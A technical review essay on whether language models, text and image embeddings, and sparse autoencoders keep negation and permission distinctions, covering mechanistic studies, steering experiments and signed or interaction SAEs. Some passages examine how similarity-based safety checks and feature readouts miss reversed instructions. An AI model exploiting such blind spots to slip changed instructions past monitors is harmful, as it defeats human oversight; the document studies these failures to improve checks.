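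Bottlenecks that take sensitivity into account preserve more. With 32 dimensions at the earliest layer of GPT-2 small, Quemy got a perplexity of 178 with a compression trained to protect the information the rest of the model uses, compared with 646 for a linear projection. Both are far above the original model's 29.3. This sensitivity also concerns only next-token prediction. A prohibition at the start of a long task may barely affect the next token but determine, thousands of tokens later, whether an action is allowed, so even these bottlenecks could give it too little weight.

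## A third account: the distinction is kept but read out wrongly

In both accounts so far, the distinction is lost. A model can also answer a negated question wrongly while its activations still contain the "not", because later steps misuse those activations. These steps may be the model's own later layers or a similarity score between two vectors. If this is common, many failures that look like lost negation should occur without any bottleneck, and changing only the later steps should repair some of them.

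### Wrong answers from models that register the "not"

The best evidence comes from *How Language Models Process Negation*, by Zhejian Zhou and colleagues. They put 162 factual questions into four templates each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The correct answers here are "frog" for the first prompt and "dog" for the second. A model passes if it gives the correct answer a higher logit than the other answer (the logit is a possible next token's raw score, before the model turns scores into probabilities).

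The six open models tested had about 7 billion parameters each, and none had been trained to follow instructions. They chose correctly on 92–97% of the affirmative prompts but on only 45–58% of the negated ones, which is about what guessing would give.

The team's second measure, sensitivity, asks only whether the "not" moves the model's preference in the right direction. Here is a pair with invented logits:

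| Prompt | "frog" | "dog" | "dog" minus "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| indeed an amphibian | 15 | 9 | −6 |
| not an amphibian | 13 | 12 | −1 |

This model fails the accuracy test on the negated prompt because it still ranks "frog" above "dog". It passes the sensitivity test because the logit difference rose from −6 to −1. A logit difference is the logarithm of a probability ratio, so "frog" went from about 400 times as likely as "dog" to less than 3 times. The six models scored 95–98% on the sensitivity test.

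Sensitivity is a weak test because it counts a rise of 0.01 as much as a rise of 5. But the choice of answer words doesn't explain the result. When Zhou and colleagues picked answer words at random, fewer than one try in 500 produced as large an average shift. Averaging over several right and wrong answers per prompt gave similar results. So the "not" nearly always has an effect, but it is often too small to change the answer.

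### How "not" reaches the answer

The team then traced the "not" through Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The relevant components are attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and MLPs, which process each position separately.

In the early layers, attention carries "not" to the negated phrase. To show this, the team took the activations at the last token of the phrase ("amphibian" in the example), kept only two principal components, and fitted a linear classifier to them. By layer 4, the classifier separated negated prompts from affirmative ones almost perfectly. Negation survived this severe low-rank projection, but the team had fitted the components to minimal pairs, the most favourable case for negation.

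Neither "not" nor "amphibian" points to dogs, so having both in the same place doesn't yet give an answer. In the middle layers, attention passes a representation of the whole negated concept to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The team calls this construction. When they replaced the attention outputs there with those from the matching affirmative prompt, some answers flipped. Blocking attention also hurt accuracy on negated prompts, most around layer 14 of Llama's 32.

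To see what these outputs contained, the team converted them directly into scores over the vocabulary. The outputs promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". A language model judge found such words for more than 80% of the prompts. The criterion was generous, since one match among the top ten words at any of nine layers was enough.

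The same attention layers also suppress words related to the original concept, such as "Europeans" when the prompt says "not in Europe". The judge found signs of this suppression for just over 30% of the prompts. MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 then turn the constructed concept into a specific answer. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) also found that a small set of attention heads, in layers four to six of the much smaller GPT-2, does much of the processing of negation. A replacement model that copies attention patterns from the original without explaining them would therefore leave out an important part of how the model processes negation.

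### Blocking late attention

Attention in the later layers, around layer 17 in Llama, counteracts this by promoting words that usually go with the concept, whether or not the prompt negates it. For example, "amphibian" promotes "frog". The team calls the attention heads that do this "shortcut heads".

They tested this by blocking attention from a chosen layer onwards. Each token could then attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no content and already receives much of the attention. The last column shows where blocking worked best.

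| Model | Negated prompts correct | Sensitivity | Correct with late attention blocked | Blocked from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

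The gains range from 8 to 21 percentage points, and affirmative accuracy was already near its normal level by the layers where blocking began. Blocking attention can't add information about negation, so the models must already have contained the information needed for the extra correct answers. This is the strongest result for the third account.

This account doesn't explain every failure. About a third of the negated answers were still wrong, and that figure slightly understates the error rate because the team chose the best layer on the same prompts. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the model never built the right concept, or because the blocked attention was useful.

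Checkpoints from OLMo-2's training suggest that accuracy near 50% reflects more than guessing. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training and later recovered, while the model was sensitive to negation from an early stage. Guessing would have kept accuracy near 50% throughout, so the drop looks like a learned pull towards the affirmative answer.

### Overruled, or too weak to win

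Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, agree that the negation signal is present when models fail but disagree about why it doesn't change the answer. They built 105,048 pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When eight models trained to follow instructions answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one 37–71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The negated questions are odd, and a model might reasonably read the "not" as a mistake, so these rates probably overstate how often models ignore negation in normal use.

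The negation took a similar route in Gemma 3-12B. It reached the end of the prompt mostly through other words, such as "the capital of", and hardly at all directly. In that position it shifted the activation in much the same direction for different questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean shift. Subtracting the mean shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The model therefore uses this negation direction, which a probe alone could not have shown.

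Zhou and colleagues blame a separate shortcut that overrides the negation, but Yoon and colleagues found that the negation mechanism is often too weak. One attention head normally retrieves the original answer by attending to words like "Spain". When the model handled negation correctly, the share of attention this head gave those words fell from 36% to 9%. When the model repeated the original answer, the share fell only from 38% to 17%. Doubling the changes that negation caused in selected MLP neurons fixed 41% of the failures, while cutting the selected heads' contribution from the answer words fixed only 5%.

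The explanations are compatible, because a correction can be too weak to overcome something pushing the other way. The experiments also differ in that one compares two given answers in models without instruction training, while the other lets instruction-trained models answer freely. But if weakness is the main problem, the third account is closer to the weak-signal account than it first appears. When the signal for negation is only just strong enough, a bottleneck that removes part of it could make the model answer as if the negation were absent.

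Yoon and colleagues also found that models don't compute which answer to exclude. Within a category, the models' MLP neurons tend to promote the same answer, whatever the original answer was. Promoting Paris, for example, helps when the prompt asks for a city that isn't the capital of Spain, but hurts when it asks for one that isn't the capital of France. The model represents that a negation is present and that the answer should be a city, but it doesn't reliably use the fact that one particular city is ruled out.

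Their repair exaggerates the change that negation already makes to the model's logits. Suppose the logits for "Madrid" and "Paris" are 12 and 8 on the original question, and 10 and 9.5 on the negated one, so Madrid still ranks first. Doubling the change gives 8 and 11, which puts Paris first, and they train the model towards that target. The more confident the original answer, the larger the margin the target requires. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on questions of the kind used in training, and from 47% to 85% on the other five sets of questions. Average scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Since the targets come from the model's own reaction to "not", the improvement again suggests that the model already had much of the information it needed.

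The evidence on binding is weaker. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B ten worked examples of a task, extracted a vector from the resulting activations, and inserted it into prompts without examples. The vector reproduced 80–90% of the answers that the models had got right with examples when the task was to pick out the negation word, but between 0% and 50% when the task was to mark which words the negation covers.

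That might mean that models represent the cue better than the scope or, as Yanaka and Yamamoto point out, that a task with a longer answer is harder to fit into one vector. The answer format mattered a lot even with examples. Qwen3-4B was right 76% of the time when it copied out the covered words, but only 33% when it gave just the last of them. If a model can identify the scope in one format but not in another, the problem seems to be at least partly in how it uses the information.

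### When the similarity score is the reader

Text embeddings, which programs usually compare by cosine similarity, raise the same question in a simpler setting. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight general-purpose embedding models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When the two sentences were unrelated, a sentence was closer to its own negation than to the other sentence in 99% of cases. Some of this closeness is expected, because a sentence and its negation share a topic. More worryingly, the negation was also closer than a real paraphrase in about 23% of cases.

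Part of this comes from wording. Negating a sentence usually changes a word or two, while a paraphrase may change nearly all of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separated the two effects with pairs that varied meaning and word overlap independently. When reversals kept most of the words and paraphrases changed most of them, the models appeared to do worse than chance, and in 13 of 18 comparisons they scored every reversal as more similar than every paraphrase. With overlap matched, the two best setups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79–90% of the time. Each cell of this design had only ten pairs, so the figures are imprecise, but the confound is real and probably affects much of the older evidence that embeddings can't represent negation.

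Keeping the distinction doesn't make a similarity score safe to use. Frias also audited a deployed check meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed meaning. It missed all 56 changes. One rewrite turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, while the check raised an alarm only below 0.60. Changing "must" to "should" was an even worse case than negation, because it tended to score as more similar to the original than a faithful rewrite did.

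An invented example shows how cosine similarity can hide a negation that is plainly in the vector. Let the three numbers stand for topic, wording and negation:

- original: (3, 1, 0.5)
- negated sentence: (3, 1, −0.5)
- paraphrase: (3, −1, 0.5)

The original sentence has a similarity of 0.95 with the negated sentence and 0.80 with the paraphrase. Multiplying the last number in all three vectors by four changes these similarities to 0.43 and 0.86. The paraphrase now correctly ranks as closer to the original, although the vectors contain no new information. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from experiments, finding that weighted combinations of dimensions hold the linguistic information and that plain cosine similarity doesn't reflect them.

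Cao tried this repair on real embeddings, giving more weight to dimensions that helped separate paraphrases from negations. Accuracy at picking the paraphrase over a simple negation rose by 4.7 points, while agreement with human similarity ratings fell by about one. On a harder test that combined negations with antonyms, 200 training examples raised the average from 59% to 74%. Rescaling dimensions can't create information, so these gains are good evidence that the original score used the embeddings badly. However, such repairs may not generalise well. One of Frias's, a rule that corrected for word overlap, reached 75% balanced accuracy on one new set of texts but only 53% on another, close to chance.

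### Image search and the limits of rereading

Image-text models embed pictures and captions in one space, and searching for "no dog" tends to return pictures of dogs. *Similarity Is Not Logic* measured this in CLIP, a widely used image-text model. For queries of the form "no X", a picture without X outscored a picture with X only 11% of the time. Yet the difference between the embeddings of "not X" and "X", used on its own, ranked the pictures correctly 70% of the time.

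The paper blames the way the score adds things up. Split the query's embedding **t** into the part that lies along the embedding of "a dog" and the remainder. For a picture with embedding **v**, the score is then

**v**·**t** = **v**·**t**(dog part) + **v**·**t**(remainder)

The first term raises the score of pictures with dogs, and the second lowers it slightly. The first term is much larger, so pictures with dogs rank higher. Multiplying the second term by increasingly large factors raised the rate of correct rankings from 12% to about 66%, without retraining.

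Amplifying the remainder didn't work for "neither A nor B", because the remainder itself scored pictures that contained the two things higher and ranked pictures correctly only 17% of the time. The third account therefore holds for one of these forms of negation and fails for the other, in the same model.

Probes on CLIP's text encoder give similarly mixed results. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe distinguished negated captions from the originals at least 99% of the time at layer 4, but that the later layers encoded negation less well than the middle ones. Some of the signal may therefore fade before the final embedding. Enough remains for the repair in *Not Just What's There* (2026), which uses a small classifier to detect negation in the final embedding and, when negation is detected, penalizes images that match the negated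 concept.

Fine-tuning has worked less consistently. Five versions of CLIP fine-tuned on negation or sentence structure still ranked "no X" correctly only 9–19% of the time. *Similarity Is Not Logic* reached 89% by scoring each concept separately and applying the logic outside the model. But in the full version of that method, a language model gets the "no" from the caption's text, so the method's success isn't evidence that the embedding kept the negation.

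*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) trained a text encoder on 248,000 examples to move each sentence's vector closer to that of a hedged version and further from that of a negated one. The average score on four negation tests rose from 32 to 54, while the score for general document retrieval fell from 43 to 36. Because this training changes what the vectors contain, the gain can't show whether negation was missing from the original vectors or present but unused. The training also treats "I will probably go" as a match for "I will go", which may teach the encoder to ignore the difference between a fact and a guess, and the negation tests wouldn't detect this.

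Newer embedding models still handle negation poorly. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) added documents with negated facts to six search collections. On most of them, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a recent Jina model lost more of the wanted information from their top 20 results than BM25, an old keyword-matching method. Linking a negation to what it negates may be a deeper problem than the similarity score. In WAVE-7B, a sound-and-text model that *The Sound of Absence* also covers, captions that negated different sounds had a similarity of 0.90. When embeddings are that close, reading them out differently may recover the "no" but not what it applies to.

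### The same negations through an SAE

Zhou and colleagues also ran one small test with a real bottleneck. They applied published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B to the MLP outputs that turn a negated concept into an answer. For each of about 20 prompts, they inspected by hand around 50 features that seemed to matter most for the negation. In 8 prompts, they found a total of 13 readable features that promoted suitable answers. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". In the other prompts, either the features were unreadable or the whole effect was attributed to reconstruction error.

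The third account says that the full activation keeps the negation, but someone who reads only SAE features doesn't have the full activation. If the reconstruction error carries the effect, the SAE has dropped something the model was using. Unreadable features are a milder problem, since the reconstruction may still hold the information. The paper doesn't report how many prompts fell into each group, and 20 prompts are too few to estimate a rate.

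Even when a model handles a negation correctly, the result is hard to use in a safety check. A feature for "Windows" reflects the result of the negation, but it could presumably also be active when a prompt simply asks about Windows, so it doesn't show that the prompt ruled anything out. To detect the negation, one would have to look at the negated phrase in earlier layers, where the "not" is still separate from the answer it leads to.

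## Does a sparse code keep negation?

Zhou and colleagues often found no readable SAE features when inspecting by hand. Nguyen and colleagues instead tested SAE features for negation by using them to change a model's translations, and got much better results.

### One feature that adds or removes a "not"

The models translated short sentences such as "He is happy with the price". At one layer, the researchers added a fixed vector to the activation of every source token. If the vector represents negation, adding it should put a "not" into the translation, and subtracting it when the source sentence is negated should remove the "not".

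A flip counted only if the translation changed polarity as intended, stayed in the right language, wasn't garbled or repetitive, and otherwise kept its content. The researchers left out sentences that the model had already translated with the wrong polarity. Human checkers agreed with the automatic scoring on 96.5% of the short sentences they judged.

The first experiment tested the negation direction in six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The direction computed from English added a negation in 48–100% of cases and removed one in 77–99%, depending on the model and language. Random vectors of the same length typically added none and removed one in at most 8% of cases.

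For three of the models, the team then turned to published SAEs. They ranked features by how much stronger they were at the verb in negated English sentences than in affirmative ones. They kept the layers where the top ten features worked well together, tried those features one at a time, and picked the best one for each model. That makes about 100 candidates for three winners. On 100 new sentence pairs per language, with verbs that hadn't appeared during selection, the three features did as follows:

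| Model | English, added / removed | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 96% / 91% | 91% / 96% | 97% / 95% | 95% / 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% / 95% | 93% / 94% | 99% / 97% | 96% / 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% / 91% | 72% / 57% | 87% / 92% | 90% / 82% |

The SAE is probably not the only cause of Llama's weak result in Vietnamese. The model's full negation direction, which doesn't depend on an SAE, also had its lowest removal rate in Vietnamese (75%).

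The same features also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to choose them, at least 87% of the time for Gemma and Qwen and at least 77% for Llama. On 216 longer sentences adapted from a standard translation benchmark, the features removed negation at least 91% of the time in all three models. Gemma's and Qwen's features added it 91–97% of the time, but Llama's did so only 68% of the time in French and 63% in Chinese. A language model scored these longer translations and accepted slightly too many. Of 1,728 outputs that people also judged, it accepted 106 that they rejected and rejected only 3 that they accepted.

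So an SAE can learn negation as a single feature that works across languages. Gemma's SAE had only about 16,000 entries, which fits the rarity explanation.

### The marker, the negated context, or both

Gemma's feature responds mainly to negation words. In 150 negated English sentences, it was active on all 150 occurrences of "not" or "cannot", and it was just as reliable on the Vietnamese "không" and the French "pas". Llama's feature responds mostly to other parts of a negated sentence. In English, it was active on the full stop in 83 of the 150 negated sentences and in none of the affirmative ones. Qwen's feature responds both to negation words and to other parts of the sentence.

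These counts are better evidence than the flip rates that the sparse code keeps negation, because they come from ordinary, unaltered sentences. They show that Gemma's code reliably keeps the cue. Binding requires information about the negation to move beyond the "not" itself, and Llama's feature shows that some of it has. But the feature could be active at the full stop simply because there was a "not" earlier. It might be equally active after "Ann called and Bo did not pay" and "Ann did not call and Bo paid".

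The short test sentences can't show whether the code records which clause is negated, because each has only one clause. The longer sentences often have more than one clause that could be negated, but the researchers marked the main clause themselves and added the vector only to its tokens. This means that they chose which clause the negation applied to.

### What steering leaves untested

Adding a feature's direction to an activation is very different from replacing the activation with its reconstruction. Since **x** = **x̂** + **e**, the steered model receives

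**x̂** + **e** + α**d**

where **d** is the feature's direction and α sets the size of the push. The reconstruction error **e** is still there. The SAE could have lost most of the original negation signal, and the experiment would still work, because the model gets the whole activation plus an extra push. The flip rates therefore show that the dictionary contains a direction the model treats as negation. They don't show how much negation would survive if the model had to run on **x̂** alone.

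This gap widens because the researchers scaled each feature's vector to four times the length of the negation direction. The push is then the same whether a real "not" raises the feature's strength by 0.1 or by 10, so a feature that contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction of real negated sentences could still get a flip rate of 95%. The results also depend heavily on the size of the push. At the layer of Gemma's feature, adding the negation direction at twice its natural length produced a negation in only 9% of English sentences, while adding it at four times its natural length produced one in 97%.

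The missing measurement would be cheap. Nguyen and colleagues derive a relation that almost provides it. If **d̂** is the average difference between the *reconstructions* of negated and affirmative sentences, then

**d̂** = **d**ₙ − (average **e** when negated − average **e** when affirmative)

where **d**ₙ is the negation direction. Take a probe direction **w** and divide **w**·**d̂** by **w**·**d**ₙ, and the result is the retention ratio. The paper doesn't report the size of the error term, but anyone with the published SAEs and sentence pairs could compute it.

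Picking the best of about 100 candidates and testing it on new sentences is a fair way to show that a good negation feature exists, but it provides little evidence about a typical layer or SAE. Probes could detect polarity perfectly in the middle layers of these models, but steering with SAE features worked well in only two to five layers per model.

The study also covers only one form of negation. The English sentences use "not" after words like "is", "can" and "will", and the French ones use "ne … pas" but not "jamais" ("never"). The study leaves prefixes such as "un-" and verbs such as "fail" and "lack" for future work. I expect a feature like Gemma's, which mostly detects the marker, to miss "access is forbidden" or "her permission has lapsed", but nobody seems to have tested this.

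### Opposites and signed features

An ordinary SAE can lose one side of a pair of opposites such as "allowed" and "forbidden", a problem that may not arise for "not". Feature strengths in such an SAE are never negative, so a feature can add its direction to the reconstruction but can't subtract it. If a model represents "allowed" as +**d** and "forbidden" as −**d**, the SAE needs two features that point in opposite directions, and if it learns only one, it loses the other side.

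A single "not" feature might be enough for negation, because its absence can stand for an affirmative sentence. Permission has at least three cases: allowed, forbidden and not mentioned. An SAE with a feature for "allowed" but none for "forbidden" could encode a ban the same way as a text that contains no rule.

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proposes allowing negative strengths. Its SAE keeps the *k* strengths with the largest absolute values. If the candidate strengths are 5, −4, 3 and −1 and *k* is 2, an ordinary TopK SAE keeps 5 and 3, while AbsTopK keeps 5 and −4. One feature the AbsTopK SAE learned was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in sentences that differed only in that word. A single feature of this kind could represent all three cases of permission, as long as whoever reads it checks its sign as well as whether it is active.

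Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with two ordinary types of SAE at eight places in four small models. AbsTopK usually had lower reconstruction error. On a test of how well a few features predict a property of the text, it ranked first at six of the eight places and last at the other two. The advantage is modest, and none of the tests targeted negation or permission.

Later work makes me doubt that signed features often capture real opposites. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained another signed SAE on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. A signed dictionary does save space, since it needs only 1 − *p*/2 times as many entries as an ordinary one if a share *p* of features come in exact opposite pairs. Their signed SAE with 16,384 entries explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one with 32,768, or slightly more, at all six places they tested.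 It also had far fewer dead features (entries that are never active).

The team then asked two language models to judge, without knowing which SAE a feature came from, whether its positive and negative sides had opposite meanings. The judges agreed on a verdict for 135 signed features, calling only 2 of them coherent opposites and most of the rest unrelated. The results were similar for AbsTopK features and for pairs of ordinary features that pointed in nearly opposite directions. When given control items taken from the same side of one feature, the judges recognised only 75% as related, but 2 out of 135 is still very low. Training rewards a signed SAE for pairing things that rarely occur together, and these needn't have opposite meanings.

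When the team pushed each signed feature to a strongly positive value and then to a strongly negative one, the two changes had largely opposite effects on the model's next-token predictions. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite effects and −1 means identical ones, signed features averaged 0.83. Pairs of nearly opposite ordinary features scored between −0.38 and −0.71, so the two features in a pair changed the predictions in partly similar ways. A signed permission feature might therefore be useful for steering, if an SAE learned one, but I know of no study that has looked for it.

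### Who may not enter?

A list of features that can't show whether Dana authorised Lee or Lee authorised Dana has the same trouble with bans, even if its features for permission and negation are perfect. Compare two rules:

- A may enter, B may not.
- B may enter, A may not.

Suppose the features are A, B, entry, permission and negation. Both rules activate all five. If every feature has the same strength in both, the reconstructions are also identical, because the order of a sum doesn't matter:

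**d**(A) + **d**(B) + **d**(entry) + **d**(permission) + **d**(negation)

Every cue has survived, but the description doesn't show who is barred.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) offers a way to measure this gap. It defines binding information as the amount by which a representation reduces uncertainty about which features belong together. One version counts only what the list of features doesn't already provide. If the two rules are equally likely, the list above leaves one bit of uncertainty. If one of eight people is barred, and each is equally likely to be that person, the list leaves three bits, however accurate the individual features are.

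An obvious reply is that an SAE doesn't produce one list per sentence. It produces one per token, and the lists could look like this:

| Token | A may enter, B may not | B may enter, A may not |
|---|---|---|
| First name | A | B |
| "enter" | entry, permission | entry, permission |
| Second name | B | A |
| "not" | negation, B | negation, A |

Now the two rules are easy to tell apart. The last row assumes that the model has carried the second name forward to "not", but the order of the tokens distinguishes the rules even without that. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies this idea to models that control robots, keeping the features at each position separate so that where a feature is active becomes part of its meaning. That is easier in a robot model, where some positions always hold camera images and others always hold actions, than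 in text, where B's name can appear anywhere.

I think this reply works for someone who studies the rule itself, token by token. It fails if they summarise the sentence by each feature's highest strength, which makes the two columns identical again. It also offers little help later in a conversation, when the model has to decide whether to open the door for B. If the model has gathered the relevant facts into one activation by then, that activation may have to represent A, B, a permission and a ban at once, and the original problem returns within a single token.

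Another reply is that the dictionary could have a single feature for the whole combination, such as "B is barred from entering". SAEs do learn features like this. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of one "red triangle" feature in place of separate features for "red" and "triangle". The combined feature can reconstruct the activation as well as the two separate ones, so training for sparsity favours it. Researchers usually treat this as a defect because it hides the parts, but here it would preserve the link.

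Combined features are a problem because each combination needs its own entry. With 1,000 people, 100 actions and two statuses, they take 200,000 entries, while separate features take 1,102. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that sparsity encourages composite features when two factors often occur together. "Not" and "allowed" probably do, but a particular employee and a particular ban almost never occur together. Combined features are therefore most likely for stock phrases and least likely for the specific permissions that an AI agent's work depends on.

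### Adding interactions between features

A third option is to keep the separate features and let them interact. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) add terms to the reconstruction for pairs and triples of features that are active on the same token:

**x̂** = **b** + Σ fᵢ**dᵢ** + λ Σ fᵢfⱼ**qᵢⱼ** + (a similar term for triples)

**qᵢⱼ** is a direction for the pair of features *i* and *j*, and λ is a learned weight. An ordinary SAE can represent "Starbucks" as "star" plus "coffee", but the sum is the same when a text mentions a star and a coffee separately. PolySAE can add a new direction when the two features occur together. It builds every **qᵢⱼ** from a small shared set of directions instead of storing a separate vector for each pair, and these shared directions add about 3% to the size of an SAE for GPT-2 small.

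Across four models and three types of SAE, the best single feature for each of six classification tasks scored about 8 points higher on average with interaction terms, while reconstruction error stayed about the same. The gains were smallest in Gemma-2-2B, the largest model tested, at 1 to 5 points. The strength of an interaction had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often its two features occurred together, so the extra terms don't simply record common pairs. A language model rated about 12% of 70,000 interactions as closely matching the combined meaning of their two features.

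The six tasks cover things like language, profession, topic and sentiment, and none involves negation or permission. The paper also reports that PolySAE's directions steer GPT-2 towards combined concepts better than an ordinary SAE's, but that experiment added only the two features' individual directions, so it doesn't test the interaction terms.

For the two rules about A and B, whether PolySAE helps depends on which features are active on each token and how strongly. If only B and negation are active at "not", an interaction between them could add a direction for "B is barred" without using up a dictionary entry. But if all five features are active on one token at the same strengths under both rules, their products are the same too, and A × negation and B × negation both appear whether A or B is barred. No decoder can fix this, however complicated, because it computes the reconstruction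 from the feature strengths alone. The encoder would have to give the two rules different strengths. PolySAE's encoder has the same form as an ordinary SAE's, though training it with the new decoder may change which features it learns. Koromilas and colleagues' results make such a change plausible for "Starbucks", but finding out whether it also happens for permissions would require a test with pairs of rules that swap only the names.

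## What low-rank projections do to polarity and truth

A low-rank projection deletes the same directions from every activation, so what it loses depends on which properties lie along those directions. Tests on word embeddings, which predate today's language models, don't show a stable order in which properties are lost. Later work on how models represent truth suggests that a projection can also keep a strong truth signal that gives the wrong answer for every sentence containing "not".

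### Which properties survive with fewer dimensions

In *The Expressive Power of Word Embeddings*, Chen, Perozzi and colleagues (2013) trained classifiers on four public sets of word embeddings to distinguish singular nouns from plurals, masculine names from feminine ones, and words with good connotations from words with bad ones. They also tested whether classifiers could tell if a pair of words were synonyms or antonyms. They then shrank the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), keeping only the top components.

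With a single dimension left, accuracy on number and gender dropped by 10–20% but was still above chance. Accuracy on sentiment dropped more, and the information about word pairs almost disappeared. Reducing the precision of each coordinate did much less harm. Keeping only the sign of every coordinate, without removing any dimensions, lowered performance by at most 7%.

The study's "polarity" test measures the sentiment of single words such as "talent" and "flaw", so it doesn't test negation. The antonym test is closer to the distinction between "allowed" and "forbidden". Chen and colleagues note that "bad" can replace "good" in a sentence as easily as "excellent" can, so training on nearby words puts all three close together. A language model also processes the rest of the sentence, so its activations may separate opposites better.

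Raunak, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, found that a principal component's variance poorly predicts how much syntactic information it holds. They split 300-dimensional embeddings into the 100 components with the most variance, the middle 100 and the 100 with the least. In fastText embeddings, the top third held 75% of the variance and the bottom third 9%, yet the bottom third better predicted how deeply nested a sentence's grammar was (57% against 51%). In GloVe embeddings, the middle third beat the top third on a sentiment test (75% against 72%), which fits the 2013 result.

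High variance still usually helped, as a lower-variance third beat a higher-variance one in only 15 of 81 comparisons across nine sentence classification tasks and three kinds of embedding. Negation wasn't among the tasks, and the setup couldn't have tested binding because each sentence vector was an average of word vectors, which doesn't depend on word order.

*Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* tests negation with pairs such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". In MPNet, one of the paper's three models, a classifier needed 26 of 768 dimensions to reach 95% of its full accuracy on negation, and 6 on polarity. In GPT-2, polarity needed more dimensions than negation.

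| Property | Example of the change | BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | is → is not | 11 | 6 | 26 |
| "Polarity" | passed → failed | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| "Factuality" | is → could be | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Tense | flows → flowed | 11 | 76 | 17 |
| Quantity | two → several | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| Definiteness | the → a | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Intensifier | easy → surprisingly easy | 19 | 4 | 347 |
| Voice | won → was won by | 30 | 1 | 263 |

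"Polarity" here means swapping a word for its opposite. "Factuality" means turning a fact into a possibility, so it is a case of epistemic modality. Factuality needed fewer dimensions than negation in all three models. This is one of the few direct comparisons between two of the four distinctions, and it does not support the idea that "could be" is more easily lost than "not".

The comparison is weak evidence about bottlenecks, though. The counts vary widely between models, from 4 to 347 for intensifiers. They are counts of original embedding coordinates, which the study ranked by how well they separated the pairs, so they show how few coordinates are enough when chosen for that purpose. PCA chooses directions by variance and might discard the useful ones. The embeddings also average over all the tokens in a sentence, so a classifier could succeed by detecting that "could" or "not" occurs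 somewhere, without any information about what the word applies to.

Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026), in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, measured how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours were still its nearest neighbours after PCA. They did not test any linguistic property. For sentences in the MiniLM encoder, the average share kept fell from 72% with 256 of the 384 dimensions to 38% with 32. Some items lost more neighbours than others, and one predictor of this was retained energy, the share of an embedding's squared length, after subtracting the average embedding, that lies in the directions PCA keeps. The link was positive in all eight settings but slight in some.

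For negation, the energy that matters is that of the difference between two sentences, since a projection can keep nearly all of each sentence's energy and none of that difference. There is a simple formula for how much of it survives. If **δ** is the average difference between the members of a set of minimal pairs, and the probe points along **δ**, then a projection onto the columns of **V** has

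retention ratio = |**V**ᵀ**δ**|² ÷ |**δ**|²

This is the retained energy of **δ**, and computing it takes only the projection and a set of minimal pairs.

### How one direction can reverse truth

Adding "not" to a true sentence makes it false, so a model that represents truth has to combine the "not" with the rest of the sentence. To see what happens if it doesn't, we can write the average activation of true affirmative sentences minus that of false ones as **g** + **p**, and the same difference for negated sentences as **g** − **p**. Any two vectors can be written this way, with **g** as half their sum and **p** as half their difference.

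**g** is then a general truth direction, running from false to true in sentences with or without a "not". **p** is the truth-by-polarity direction, running from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. Some papers call **p** the polarity direction, which makes it easy to confuse with the negation direction. **p** can't show whether a sentence contains a "not", because true affirmative sentences and false negated ones lie toward the same end of it.

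Now train a probe on affirmative sentences alone, so that it points along **g** + **p**. If **g** and **p** are perpendicular, the average gap between true and false sentences along the probe is

affirmative: (**g** + **p**)·(**g** + **p**) = |**g**|² + |**p**|²

negated: (**g** + **p**)·(**g** − **p**) = |**g**|² − |**p**|²

If **g** has length 1 and **p** has length 2, the gaps are 5 and −3, so true negated sentences score lower than false ones. With the lengths swapped, the gaps are 5 and 3, and the probe works on both kinds of sentence. With equal lengths, the probe finds no average difference between true and false negated sentences. Only the first line depends on **g** and **p** being at right angles, because the cross terms in the second cancel.

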